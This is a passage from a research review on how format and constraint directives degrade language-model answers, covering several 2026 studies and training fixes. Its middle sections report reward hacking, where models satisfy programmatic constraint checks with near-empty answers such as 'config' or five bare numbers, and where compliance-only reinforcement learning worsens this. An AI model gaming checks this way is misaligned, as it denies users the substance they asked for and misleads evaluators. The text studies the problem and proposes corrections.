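Fan argues that a format does no harm when a model has spare capacity. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with these results. Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same without JSON, so we can't tell from those scores which had spare capacity. Inferring it from how much each score fell with JSON would make the explanation circular. Fan also found that Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition maths fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, which suggests that a format harms even strong models when the problems are hard enough. This is weak evidence, because the drop amounts to seven problems out of 133.

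Letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovers most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Reasoning before a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11, but it didn't restore the quality of writing in LaTeX. Fan used a similar method to recover 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Because these experiments measured accuracy, they show more clearly than the comma experiments that the model still has the ability it seemed to have lost.

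### Constraints the answer already met

A directive can make a model's answer worse even when it asks for nothing new. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had solved and described five features of each successful answer, such as its method, length and structure. They added these to the prompt as constraints and ran the model again. The model could have met every constraint by repeating its earlier answer.

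Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks it had already solved, averaged over maths, questions that combine several facts, and code. Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters still solved between 65% and 82% of theirs. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of IFEval's constraints but still solved only 50.8% of its coding tasks, so following instructions well did little to prevent this loss.

Some of this loss has nothing to do with directives, because a model solves some tasks partly by luck and will fail some of them on a second attempt. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to be as long as the constrained prompts but added no constraints. Llama 3.1 8B kept 92.6% of its solved problems with the longer wording and 87.2% with the constraints, so more than half of its loss occurred without any constraints. For GLM-Z1-32B, the figures were 97.9% and 89.9%, so most of its loss came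 from the constraints.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Models can also neglect the underlying request almost completely. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) scored compliance and quality separately on IFBench. Programs checked the constraints, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the underlying request.

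In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation scored 9.33 for quality when the prompt had no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That answer passed the check for five numbers but scored 2.00 for quality.

All the leading models in this comparison answered well without constraints but less well with them, and the models that complied most lost the most quality. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. The judges rated the answers against the request alone, so they could mark down an odd form that the constraint required. A ban on repeating words also limits what an explanation can include. But neither point justifies replying with five numbers and no explanation.

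Reinforcement learning can make this worse. When the reward comes only from a compliance check, a model can get it without helping the user, a form of reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the constraint prompts released with IFBench. Average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a similar drop after constraint training, from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval.

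One prompt asked for an explanation of some code, with no word used more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound three-sentence explanation that followed the rule. After training, it answered only "config". Both answers earn full reward, but a short answer has fewer chances to break the rule, so training can favour brevity even on prompts the model already handled well. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points among answers that passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where training turned a failure into a pass.

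Yoon and colleagues explain what the reward leaves out using Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x).

The first factor on the right is high if the response meets the constraint, and the second is high if the response is a likely answer to the request. A program that checks whether the response meets the constraint rewards only the first factor.

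Their correction, CALIF, adds a limited reward for the second. It uses a frozen copy of the model from before training to compute the response's average log-probability per token, given the request without the constraint. Call this ℓ. Before training, the frozen model also writes one answer with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, and their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits. In the usual case, where ℓ₀ is the lower of the two, the reward is

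- the compliance score alone if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the compliance score plus 0.1 if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response meets at least one constraint
- zero if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

The upper limit is there because very predictable text isn't necessarily good. When the team rewarded likelihood without a limit, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

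| Average of five model configurations | Compliance on IFBench | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Trained on compliance alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in compliance. The loss may matter less than it seems, because some of the extra passes under ordinary training were answers like "config". On three other tests, which also assess the answer's content, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while training on compliance alone beat them on 14.

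A high likelihood doesn't make an answer true. CALIF also only kept quality near its mediocre starting level. In a comparison on Tülu 3 8B, a bonus from a larger judge model produced slightly better answers on IFBench (5.43 against 5.23) but lower compliance, and it required running the larger model throughout training.

### Scoring the task and its constraints together

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by making the content of the answer one of the constraints. Its test, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks that ask for a document on a given topic. Most tasks supply an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. For example, one section of a document about the ice hockey world championships must describe the tournament's origins, be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check the language and how often the word appears,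 and a judge model checks the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%, so a well-formatted document with little content scores badly.

The strongest models do well when constraints apply to single sections. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.90. When there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document, the same models scored 0.71, 0.84 and 0.72, even though these tasks had far fewer constraints. This may be because a constraint on the whole document can fail anywhere in it, or because some of these tasks are impossible, since Goldstein and colleagues don't check whether a task's constraints conflict. The judge is also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators.

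The team also trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, a prompt set that rewards only compliance with verifiable constraints, and on their own LIFT-Train, which also scores content.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFTrain clearly improved IFBench scores, but it also shortened the median answer to held-out prompts from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 as training continued. Some answers that earned a high reward consisted only of the required keywords. Training on LIFT-Train didn't have this effect, and neither did training on a version of it without outlines. The content requirements probably made the difference, though the two training sets also differ in topic. Scores changed little on AdvancedIF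 and ComplexBench, which include criteria beyond verifiable constraints. LIFT-Train also hardly improved IFBench scores, so rewarding content doesn't by itself teach a model to meet unfamiliar constraints.

Compliance scores can therefore rise while answers get worse. Yet according to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used service that ranks AI models, judges instruction following by IFBench's compliance score alone. Adding an average quality score would help, but it wouldn't show whether the same answers were both good and compliant. If 60% of a model's answers comply and 60% are good, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To find the actual share, a test has to score each answer on both compliance and quality.

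The measured loss in quality also depends on how researchers measure it. When a judge rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the directives lowered quality by 3.5%. When the same judge compared the answers side by side, the loss was 23.4%. Seeing the fuller answer probably makes omissions easier to detect. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the first covers clarity and helpfulness as well as depth, while the second covers only comprehensiveness. A judge that sees both answers may also favour the longer one.

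An answer to a directive such as "under 50 words" is better compared with one that the model first wrote freely and then cut to under 50 words. Both would obey the directive, so any difference in quality would come from how the model handled the directive. Comparing the answer with an unconstrained one would be unfair, because the user asked for less.
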